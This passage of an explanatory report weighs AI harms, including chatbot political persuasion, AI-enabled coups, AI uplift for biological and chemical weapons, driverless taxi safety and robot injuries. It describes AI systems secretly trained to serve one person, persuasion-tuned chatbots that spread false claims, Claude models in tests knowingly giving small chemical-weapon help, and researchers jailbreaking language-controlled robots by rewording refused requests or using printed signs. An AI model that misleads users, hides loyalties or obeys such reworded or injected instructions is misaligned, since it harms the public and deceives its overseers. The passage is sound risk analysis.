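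The persuasive models worked mainly by giving people a lot of information, much of it wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made a model more persuasive also made it less accurate. This loss of accuracy is more troubling than the size of the persuasive effect, because a campaign that trains a chatbot only to win votes may produce one that misleads people, even if nobody asked for that.

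Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, studied whether chatbots can change people's support for candidates, which is usually harder to change than an opinion on a single policy. Before the 2024 US election, they assigned more than 2,000 people to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. About six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, according to Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*. Lin and colleagues found that this effect was larger than the usual effect of a television advert. They ran similar experiments in Canada and Poland in 2025, and opposition voters there moved by about 10 points.

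### From a paid participant to a voter

These experiments show how a persuasive chatbot affects people who were paid to talk to it. A voter can close the chat, and most would never open it, because few people want to spend six minutes arguing with a chatbot that supports the other party.

Suppose 2% of voters tried such a chatbot and each moved by 3.9 points. The average for the whole electorate would move by 0.08 points, or about 0.03 after a month if 40% of the effect lasted. These shifts also don't necessarily change votes, since someone whose support for Harris rises from 10 to 14 out of 100 will still vote for Trump. Voters also hear from the other side, which may have a chatbot of its own.

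The calculation changes if people already use the chatbot for something else. Many ask an ordinary AI assistant about the news or how to vote, and its maker doesn't need to lure them anywhere. A slant in a popular assistant could therefore reach far more people than a campaign's own chatbot, and would be harder to notice. The experiments don't show that any company has done this on purpose. They do suggest that the people who decide how such a system is trained have an unusual kind of political influence. (OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk in 2025, a decision that a later section discusses.)

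### Whether rulers will still need people

Even a dictator needs soldiers and officials to carry out orders, and workers to produce the wealth that pays for both. If enough of them refuse, the ruler is in trouble. When President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in December 2024, he sent troops to parliament, but many soldiers and police officers were deliberately slow to carry out their orders. Lawmakers got into the building and voted against the decree within hours.

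Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove a check on rulers by replacing the people who might refuse to obey them. Autonomous weapons would fire on a crowd if ordered to, unless someone had designed them to refuse. AI systems doing officials' work could read every message and process every arrest without leaking anything to a newspaper. And if machines did most of the work in the economy, a general strike would put little pressure on the ruler.

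They also worry about secret loyalties, where someone inside an AI company trains a system to serve one person while it appears to serve its buyers. If an army installed such a system, that person could start a coup using weapons that everyone thought were under lawful control.

The history of oil offers some support for the economic part of the argument. Governments that rely on oil revenue don't need to tax their citizens much, and many political scientists think this helps autocrats stay in power. The comparison is imperfect. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that AI might be less dangerous where institutions are already strong.

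The best objection is that rulers with AI would still depend on people, though different ones. Someone has to repair the robots, run the power stations and supply the chips, and any of those people could refuse too. Courts, parliaments and rival states would also have AI, and developers could train military systems to reject illegal orders. Human soldiers are also a less reliable check than the South Korean case suggests, since soldiers in Beijing fired on the crowds in 1989.

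This objection is strong for now, because robots can't yet patrol a city and no government has replaced its army or civil service with AI. It weakens as a ruler comes to depend on fewer people, because a thousand technicians are much easier to watch, bribe or threaten than a million soldiers. Training weapons to refuse illegal orders would help only if the ruler couldn't have them retrained. The danger is serious, but the argument gives little basis for predicting when it will arrive, so experts ranking risks over the next two years could reasonably place it low.

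Influence over government can also become concentrated in more ordinary ways, such as through campaign spending. By July 2026, political groups focused on AI had spent $43.3 million on congressional races, according to WYSU (2026). Supporters and opponents of AI were both spending heavily, and industries lobbied in much the same way long before AI. This spending is not evidence that AI can replace soldiers.

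### Why political harm is hard to score

Political harm has no obvious dollar value. Comparing a rigged election with a $1 billion fraud requires deciding what a fair election is worth, and reasonable people could give answers that differ by a factor of a thousand.

The effects can also be slow. If voters gradually stop believing the news, the result ten years later may be a government that nobody can hold to account. By then there will have been recessions, scandals and perhaps a war, any of which could also explain the loss of accountability.

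The hardest problem is that nobody can rerun an election without AI. An effect large enough to decide an election can also be far too small to measure. Suppose 5 million people vote and the winner leads by 10,000. A fake that persuaded just over 5,000 people, or 0.1% of voters, to switch from the winner to the runner-up would have changed the result. Detecting an effect that small in a randomised experiment would, by the usual statistical standards, require nearly 4 million people who saw the fake and as many who didn't, which is more people in total than voted.

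The finding that AI changed no major result in 2024 is therefore convincing for landslides and much less so for close races.

The UK Government's forecast is hard to judge because officials never said whether "significant" meant common or proven to cause damage. By 2025, political uses of AI were nearly as common as digital ones, but they had caused far less proven damage, since fraud victims could document their losses with bank statements. Experts surveyed in 2025 and 2026 still had to put a number on political harm.

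### Whether the fears were exaggerated

People have predicted a flood of AI misinformation several times, but it did not come. OpenAI held back its GPT-2 text generator in 2019 partly because of this concern, and people gave similar warnings before the 2020 US election and after Meta released its LLaMA model in 2023. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* concludes that people have overestimated AI's influence on election outcomes.

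Kapoor and Narayanan argue that people mostly look for stories that fit what they already believe, and that partisans can find plenty of those without AI, so additional fakes compete for the same readers. They add that this applies best to polarised countries with close races, where both sides already reach their voters. It may not hold in a country with a weak press and one dominant party.

The usual reply is that election results are the wrong measure of AI's harm. IFES, an organisation that supports elections around the world, warns in *Brave New Ballot* against becoming complacent because of the early evidence. In Walker (2026), *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, experts worry that voters will start to doubt what is real as well as fall for fakes. A politician caught on a genuine recording can then dismiss it as AI-generated, an advantage researchers call the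 liar's dividend.

Experiments give only partial support to the worry that politicians can escape real scandals by calling them fake. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno showed Americans reports of real political scandals, and then the politicians' false claims that the stories were misinformation. The claims won back some support when the scandal was reported in text, but not when people had seen it on video. But the experiments took place before realistic AI video became common, and people may trust footage less now.

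In a University of California San Diego survey cited by NHPR, about 61% of Americans were concerned that deepfakes had affected the 2026 midterms. That concern doesn't show how many people were deceived. *Don't Panic Yet*, a long review of the evidence, argues that alarmist talk about AI could itself reduce people's trust in democracy. If trust falls, it will be hard to tell how much of the fall comes from deepfakes and how much from hearing about them.

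The sceptics have so far been right about votes, but neither side has good evidence about trust. Those who fear a loss of trust should say what would prove them wrong. One test would be to show people genuine footage every year and record how many believe it is real. If that number stayed steady while fakes multiplied, the fear would look exaggerated.

### When political harm becomes physical

Repression is the clearest route from political harm to injury. In Xinjiang, in western China, police used a data system that collected information about residents and flagged some as suspicious. According to leaked government documents published in 2019, the system flagged 24,412 people in one week of June 2017, and the authorities sent more than 15,000 of them to detention camps. Former detainees have described beatings and torture. The detentions, a political harm because they took away people's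 rights, led to physical harm.

That system predates generative AI, but newer tools could do the same work with fewer officials. In February 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and that ChatGPT had refused. The user had also asked it to edit reports on covert operations against critics at home and abroad. OpenAI saw signs of a large and sustained effort to suppress dissent, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). The article doesn't connect the operations to any injury, so on this evidence they count only as political harm.

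Incitement can work much faster. After a teenager murdered three girls in Southport, England, in July 2024, a false story spread online that the killer was a Muslim asylum seeker. Rioters attacked a mosque the next day and injured more than 50 police officers. The false story was plain text that anyone could have typed, and it drew a crowd without a convincing video, though one might have spread it further. There seems to be no well-documented case in which an AI-generated fake alone set off deadly violence.

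## Help with biological and chemical weapons since 2023

A system that only produces text could cause mass death most directly by helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon. By 2025, AI models could answer practical virology questions better than most virologists. But in the largest laboratory trial so far, beginners who had AI were no more likely to finish the main tasks than beginners who had only the internet. That trial used models from summer 2025, and nobody seems to have published a repeat with newer ones.

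Most research on AI and weapons concerns biology because some biological weapons can spread from person to person. A single release of such a weapon could kill people on other continents, whereas a chemical weapon harms only the people it reaches.

### From intent to release

An attacker has to get through five stages, and AI could help more with some than with others.

| Stage | How AI could help | What still stands in the way |
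|---|---|---|
| Intent | A chatbot may encourage someone who already wants to kill | Very few people want to kill thousands |
| Knowledge | It can explain published science and answer follow-up questions | A beginner may not notice a wrong answer |
| Materials | It can help with planning | Suppliers can refuse or report an order |
| Laboratory skill | It can suggest why an experiment failed | Someone still has to do the work by hand |
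| Release | It can help with planning | The attacker has to act without getting caught |

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, got through all five with a chemical weapon. In 1995 its members released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people. Its earlier attempts to use biological weapons seem to have harmed nobody, although the cult had plenty of money and trained scientists. This is a good reason to think biological weapons are hard to make, but it is less reassuring about AI, because some of the cult's failures came from basic mistakes that a good adviser might have caught.

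### Three ways to measure uplift

Question tests, the cheapest method, compare a model's score on hard questions with that of experts. Nobody uses the answers to carry out a task, so these tests measure the model's knowledge but not how much it would help an attacker.

In a planning exercise, one group has AI and the internet, another has only the internet, and specialists grade each group's plans. Laboratory trials compare groups in the same way, but the participants do real work with harmless materials. These trials most closely resemble the real danger, but they take months, and companies have usually released better models by the time a trial ends.

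### Plans on paper

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked small teams to plan a biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two AI models. Walsh (2024) reports in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that there were 15 teams of three people. According to AI CERTs, a company that offers AI certifications, each team could spend up to 80 hours on its plan, and judges scored the plans on a nine-point scale.

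The teams with AI did not do significantly better or worse than the teams without it. RAND, the American research organisation that ran the exercise, concluded that the models of the time did not measurably change the risk of an attack. Walsh warned against treating this as conclusive, because with so few teams, only a very large benefit would have stood out from the ordinary differences between teams.

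OpenAI tested GPT-4 at about the same time with 50 biology experts and 50 students. The benefit was mild and could have been due to chance, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence.

The results looked different a year later. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants who could use Claude without its safeguards scored much higher than those with only the internet, and their plans contained far fewer critical failures. In a 2026 trial with PhD-level biologists, plans earned 64% of the available points with AI and 37% without it, though the graders thought even the best plans would not fully work.

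These trials show that AI can improve a written plan. They can't show whether the person who wrote it could carry it out.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

In 2025 SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, and several partners published the Virology Capabilities Test. Its questions cover practical laboratory problems, such as why an experiment has failed. Each question lists 4 to 10 statements, and the test-taker must select every true one (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*).

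Virologists answered questions in their own specialities, with 15 to 30 minutes for each question and access to any resource except AI or their colleagues. They scored about 22% on average. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44% and did better than 94% of the virologists, a result that METR (2026) cites as a turning point.

The scoring exaggerates the difference. If every question has six statements and an expert judges each one correctly 78% of the time, the expert would get all six right about 23% of the time (0.78⁶). A model that judges each statement correctly 87% of the time would get all six right about 43% of the time, and so score almost twice as high.

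*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a newer AI model, points out that the test excludes explicitly hazardous material and measures knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon. That model's score covers only the 107 of the 279 questions that need no pictures, so it isn't directly comparable with scores on the full test.

### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help beginners in a real laboratory. In summer 2025 Active Site, a non-profit, recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models, whose filters against dangerous requests were switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

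Over eight weeks the participants had 39 four-hour sessions. They worked on harmless versions of the steps needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that doesn't cause disease. The researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory, but the only instruction was safety training and a short course on using AI. The people who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

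While the trial was running, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict how many participants would complete all three core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues compare the predictions with the outcome in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate forecasts.

| | Internet only | AI and internet |
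|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast of all 77 people | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% (5 people) | 5.2% (4 people) |

Virologists made the worst predictions, even though they know the work best. Only 17 of them took part, so this may be partly chance, but it is a reason for caution when ranking threats by asking specialists. People who have done a task for many years may have forgotten how hard it was to learn.

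The trial had only nine successes in total, so it can't rule out a moderate benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Participants with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks and got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group.

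When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. They chose this analysis after they had the main results, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned. The estimate suggests that AI gave beginners a modest advantage, and a fivefold one is unlikely.

### Why good answers did not help more

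Experts wrote the questions in the virology test and included the relevant facts in the right terms, so the questions were easier to answer than a beginner's would be. Beginners may not know what to ask or whether to trust the answer, a problem the Turing Institute's team described in 2023.

Zhang and colleagues tested novices with and without AI on tasks done entirely on a computer, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But the AI models often did better alone than with a novice, which suggests that the novices were not making full use of them.

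The models also gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' chats and notebooks from the laboratory trial. In the DNA task, 60 people in the AI group requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. But many had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used a combination and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

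By the original count, 12 of the 56 people who had the right materials succeeded (21%), which makes manual skill look like the main obstacle. By the new count, 12 of 29 succeeded (41%). The higher figure may overstate the average beginner's chance of success, because people who chose correctly were perhaps also more careful in the laboratory.

Practical skill, or tacit knowledge, still matters, but specialists disagree about how much. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, probably because a technique is easier to copy from a video than from a written description.

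Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that people rely too much on tacit knowledge, or skill gained through practice, as a barrier to biological weapons. A beginner can learn basic manual techniques within weeks, whereas learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. They think the simplest routes to a biological weapon need only the basic skills. As evidence that many people can learn these skills, they cite the 7,500 students who enter an international competition to engineer living things each year.

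Those students usually have teachers and no need to hide their work, so they are a poor guide to how well a lone attacker would do. The trial provides some evidence for each side. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, many more than the researchers had expected. Yet 94% of all participants failed to complete the three core tasks, even though they were given the materials.

A real project would also require an attacker to obtain the materials, set up a laboratory and combine the steps. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks and get help from other people. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* says nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate AI's real-world effect.

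### Whether the result holds for newer models

A finding that AI gives little help applies only to the models the researchers tested. RAND's 2024 result was already a poor guide to the models of 2025, at least for written plans.

The laboratory result may also become outdated. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back and respond much better to badly written questions. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that current models can accurately guide a user through a complete procedure for producing a live virus. Beginners today would probably do better if bad advice was a large part of the problem, but only slightly better if the main problem was poor manual skill.

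After seeing the results, the forecasters expected slow progress. They predicted that 7% of the AI group would complete the core tasks if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They had overestimated AI's help the first time, so they may have overcorrected. GovAI recommends running a trial every six months, which would test these forecasts.

People with some training may gain more from AI than beginners because they can ask precise questions and spot errors. Anthropic has said that its 2025 models could not meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous research, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*. Its newer models can handle much more complex work, so the company tightened its safeguards. No published laboratory trial seems to compare trained biologists with and without AI, although they are the most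 likely to succeed.

AI agents can also operate specialised software that designs proteins or predicts how a virus might change. Using this software normally requires expertise. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven models and found that many chose a suitable tool about 80% of the time when the question was simple. All of them did worse when the question described a realistic project, and few could run the tools with perfect consistency. The leading commercial models also refused many of the riskier requests. An attacker who obtained a design would still have to do all the laboratory work.

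### How forecasters changed their estimates

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%. When they assumed that AI had gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, their median estimate rose to 1.5%, according to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*.

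An epidemic with a 0.3% annual chance of killing 100,000 people has an expected toll of 300 deaths a year. If the chance is 1.5%, the expected toll is 1,500. On these figures alone, the epidemic would rank far below road crashes, which kill more than a million people a year.

The 100,000 deaths in the survey question is only a minimum, and the worst epidemics could be hundreds of times larger. Suppose that one in twenty epidemics that met this minimum killed 20 million people and the rest killed about 100,000 each. At a 1.5% yearly risk, the largest epidemics would add 15,000 expected deaths a year, about ten times as many as the rest. The case for ranking this threat highly therefore depends mostly on how many people the largest epidemics would kill, which the survey question did not measure.

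The fivefold rise may also be exaggerated, because people may overreact to hypothetical questions. By the time the Institute surveyed forecasters about the laboratory trial, o3 had already beaten most virologists on the test. If that ability raised the risk to 1.5%, the new forecasts should have been close to that figure, but their median was 0.3%.

The second survey had a different mix of respondents and also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. The first covered several AI abilities. Despite these differences, the gap in their results suggests that passing the test seemed less alarming once it had happened.

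Parry and colleagues then told the forecasters the trial's results. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. The median rose to 0.7% when the forecasters considered an imaginary future trial in which 25% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 5% of the internet group.

Most of these changes are small compared with the disagreement among the forecasters. Before they saw the results, the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The estimates also cover accidental leaks from laboratories, so only part of the risk comes from attackers.

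### Whether this threat should come first

The main argument for ranking biological weapons first is the scale of harm they could cause. Nobody can recall a contagious virus, whereas a bank can refund a fraud victim and a power company can repair a substation. Waiting for clear evidence is also unusually dangerous, because the first clear evidence might be an epidemic. Anthropic adds that cheaper DNA synthesis and standard laboratory kits have made materials easier to obtain, weakening a barrier that used to protect the public.

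AI could raise the risk of an attack by enabling more people to make biological or chemical weapons, even if no one became more willing to use them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 people are able to make such a weapon and each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in a given year. There would be about one attempt every ten years. If AI raised the number of capable people to a million, there would be about one attempt a year.

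People who rank the threat lower doubt that a lack of knowledge is what stops attackers. Very few people want to cause an epidemic, which could kill their own families and supporters too. Attackers also have easier options, such as guns and vehicles. Suppliers can screen orders, and the United States recently imposed new rules on buying synthetic DNA, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, considers the net effect of today's chatbots on biological risk relatively limited, according to the Greek news site enikos.gr, which cites a New York Times analysis.

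*What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that in a 2022 forecasting tournament, both experts and superforecasters thought biological risks were less likely to cause a catastrophe than AI or nuclear weapons. These forecasts were made before ChatGPT was released, so they provide little evidence of how much AI has added to biological risks since then.

The record so far also supports ranking this risk lower by likelihood. AI seems to have played no important part in any documented mass attack with a biological or chemical weapon. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has started a weapons project by itself. The UK Government's 2023 forecast that supply chains would still impede sophisticated attacks in 2025 was correct, although it was a very safe one. The Turing Institute's doubts about how much chatbots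 would help beginners also proved justified, at least until mid-2025.

But three years without such an epidemic is only weak evidence that the risk is low. Even if the yearly risk were 1.5%, the chance of having none in three years would be about 96%.

Chemical weapons are probably more likely than biological weapons to kill people, since Aum succeeded with one after failing with biological weapons, but an attack would usually stay in one place. There is also less evidence on how much AI helps with chemical weapons, and there seems to be no published equivalent of the laboratory trial with beginners. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that in some of Anthropic's tests, two Claude models knowingly gave small amounts of help with chemical weapon development.

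The most worrying users found so far were working scientists. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases in which scientists had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Anthropic banned the accounts but could not say that the scientists intended harm, because the same research can lead to a vaccine. One case involved a grant application for work on making a virus spread more easily, and there were signs that the work was for a military research body.

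Anthropic notes that US intelligence agencies think several states probably still have biological and chemical weapons programmes. A state laboratory already has money, equipment and trained staff, so the barriers that stopped most of the beginners in Boston would hardly slow it down. AI would add less to such a laboratory's abilities, but a small improvement there could matter more than a large one for someone without basic laboratory skills.

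## Injuries and deaths from vehicles, robots, chatbots and military systems

People have already died in events involving AI on roads and in wars, and possibly after conversations with chatbots, while an AI-enabled biological attack is still only a forecast. The best evidence concerns Waymo's driverless taxis, which injure people much less often than human drivers do. The deadliest event covered here was an American missile strike on an Iranian school in February 2026. Planners had used AI software to prepare the strike. Rankings that exclude military uses omit such events.

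### Driverless taxis compared with human drivers

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By June 2026 its cars had travelled 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
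|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag goes off in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

This amounts to about 840 fewer crashes with injuries, 55 of them serious or fatal. A list of accidents would hide this benefit because it would include the roughly 180 injury crashes Waymo's cars had but not the 840 that were avoided. The list would also get longer as the taxis replaced more human drivers, even if the roads became safer. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety offices, complains in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

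### How the comparison works

Raw crash counts are misleading because self-driving car companies and human drivers follow different reporting rules. Until June 2025, American companies had to report almost any contact. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives the example of a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Human drivers usually have to report only injuries or damage above about $1,000, and roughly half of all crashes go unreported to the police.

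Waymo therefore focuses on crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags. It uses police records and mileage from the areas where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its taxis drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would still be 74%, down from 82%.

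The comparison between Waymo and human drivers also has to count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. The second figure is the fair one to compare with Waymo's, because a Waymo usually crashes with somebody else's car, whose mileage Waymo doesn't count.

### Testing Waymo's figures

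Waymo has an interest in the result, so an independent check is valuable. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used a different method in *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). They read reports of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22%.

By this standard, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers in the same cities. They had 81% fewer crashes with injuries, which is very close to Waymo's own figure. Information on injuries was missing from the reports of seven of the 64 crashes. If someone was hurt in all seven, the reduction in crashes with injuries would be about 72%.

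Waymo had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin, its crash rate was about the same as the human rate, though that comparison is based on few crashes.

Part of the difference in injuries arises because driverless cars are often empty. A human-driven car always has at least one person inside who could be injured, while nearly half of the 64 Waymo crashes involved a car with nobody inside. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) measured this effect across all driverless operators. Among the more serious crashes, 66% of those involving human drivers injured someone, compared with 28% for driverless cars. The driverless rate rose to 44% when Jang counted only cars with people inside, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap.

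Jang's calculation is about how bad crashes are once they happen, and doesn't explain why Waymo has fewer of them. Waymo replies that airbags go off even when the car is empty, and that crashes that set off airbags fell by as much as crashes with injuries. It also reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, who can be hurt whether or not the car has passengers.

Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's driverless cars 40% less often than they rear-ended human-driven ones, although the sample was too small to rule out equal rates. This finding does not support another concern, that driverless cars brake so suddenly that other drivers run into them. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human-driven cars did.

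The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a Waymo that beats it isn't necessarily safer than a careful, sober person. The average is still the right comparison for estimating how many injuries the taxis prevent, if their passengers would otherwise have travelled with average drivers.

Driverless taxis could also add traffic, partly because they drive empty between passengers. At Waymo's injury rate, they would have to drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before total injuries rose. But for passengers who would otherwise have taken the bus, the taxi may be less safe.

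### Whether driverless taxis save lives

It is too early to tell whether driverless cars reduce deaths. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024. Human drivers in the same cities had about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would average 1.1 fatal crashes over the 50 million miles that Waymo drove, and would have none about a third of the time by chance.

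Human drivers would be expected to have about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles, so even a perfect record for Waymo would have saved only a few lives so far. Far more could be saved in the future, since crashes kill more than 35,000 Americans a year. But Waymo's figures exclude freeways and come from cities that get little snow.

A driverless car can be involved in a fatal crash without being at fault. In August 2026 a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and sent him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026).

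Two earlier cases involving other companies were more clearly failures of the technology. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and in 2023 a Cruise car dragged a woman whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Both companies later ended their driverless programmes.

A fleet can have a low average injury rate even when all its vehicles share a fault. According to the National Transportation Safety Board, Waymo's cars in Austin and Atlanta repeatedly drove past stopped school buses with flashing lights, and the company recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to update their software.

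The following month, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote worker to confirm whether the bus's signals were active. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past (Land Line, *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus*, 2026). In November, federal regulators began examining whether the update had worked, since most of the reported incidents happened after it (The Machine Record, *NHTSA opened a recall query*). Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, but the same fault in thousands of cars could eventually hurt many children.

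### Tesla's robotaxis and driver assistance

Waymo's record is weak evidence about other companies, most of which don't publish their mileage. In *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, Jacobs reports that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin crashed nine times in about 500,000 miles in 2025, or once every 55,000 miles. Each car had an employee aboard who could intervene. Jacobs compares the robotaxis' crash rate with one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles for human drivers.

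This comparison is too harsh on Tesla. The human figure seems to count crashes instead of vehicles, and the national totals Waymo cites imply that a vehicle is in a crash about once every 300,000 miles. Tesla's nine crashes also include minor ones. If only 22% were worth reporting to the police, as in the IIHS sample, Tesla would have had about two such crashes, or one every 250,000 miles. That is close to the human rate, but two crashes are far too few to show whether the cars are safe.

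Many more Teslas have driver assistance, which steers and brakes but requires a person to watch the road. In 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) found at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' foreseeable misuse of Tesla's Autopilot had apparently played a role. In March 2026 it stepped up an investigation into nine crashes in fog, glare and similar conditions, and the investigation could lead to a recall of 3.2 million cars, according to Associated Press' *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026). Tesla said newer software would have prevented three of the nine crashes.

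*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes three crashes in which a Tesla system was reportedly on. This doesn't show that the system caused them, and the public records are heavily redacted. Courts can sometimes learn more. In 2025, for example, a Florida jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 death that occurred after a driver using Autopilot looked away to pick up his phone.

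### Injuries from robots

Larry Layne, a researcher at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, counted 41 robot-related deaths in American workplaces from 1992 to 2017. In 78% of cases, a robot moving under its own power struck the victim, often during maintenance. Nathan Sanders and colleagues later found 77 robot accidents in federal reports of severe injuries from 2015 to 2022. Fixed robots mostly cut off fingers or broke bones in the head and torso, while mobile robots mostly broke legs and feet.

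Most of these robots probably repeated programmed movements and used no AI, so the figures are a poor measure of harm from AI. In a more relevant case, a robot that lifted boxes of peppers in South Korea crushed a worker to death in 2023, reportedly because it misidentified him as a box.

Robots also take over dangerous work, a benefit that accident counts don't include. Rania Gihleb and colleagues found that American regions that adopted more robots had fewer workplace injuries, with a typical difference in adoption between regions associated with about 1.2 fewer injuries a year per 100 workers. The same regions had more deaths from drugs and alcohol, perhaps because people lost jobs, so the overall effect on health is less clear.

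### Robots that follow spoken or written instructions

Some newer robots take orders in ordinary language. A language model receives the order along with images or a description of the room and breaks the task into steps, such as going to a table and picking up a cup. Other software turns each step into motor commands. Some systems skip the written steps and produce movements directly.

A robot controlled by a language model can act on the model's mistakes or on an attacker's instructions. In 2024 Alexander Robey and colleagues tested a robot dog, a wheeled robot and a simulated self-driving car. By rewording requests that the language models would normally refuse, they got all three systems to accept every harmful task they tried, including hitting pedestrians. Other researchers have shown that a robot can follow instructions on a printed sign that its camera sees, so an attacker may not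 need access to its software.

Andrew Hundt and colleagues tested language models on decisions that a household robot might face, without operating any real robots. Every model failed, and some approved taking away a disabled person's wheelchair or cane. An order to do this may contain no violent words, so a filter that looks only for violent words would miss it.

There seems to be no documented injury from a hostile instruction to a language-controlled robot outside a laboratory. The best protection is probably a separate system that limits the robot's speed and force and stops it near people, because it works even if the language model follows a hostile instruction. Such a system wouldn't stop a robot from blocking a fire exit, however.

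### Lawsuits over suicide and medical advice

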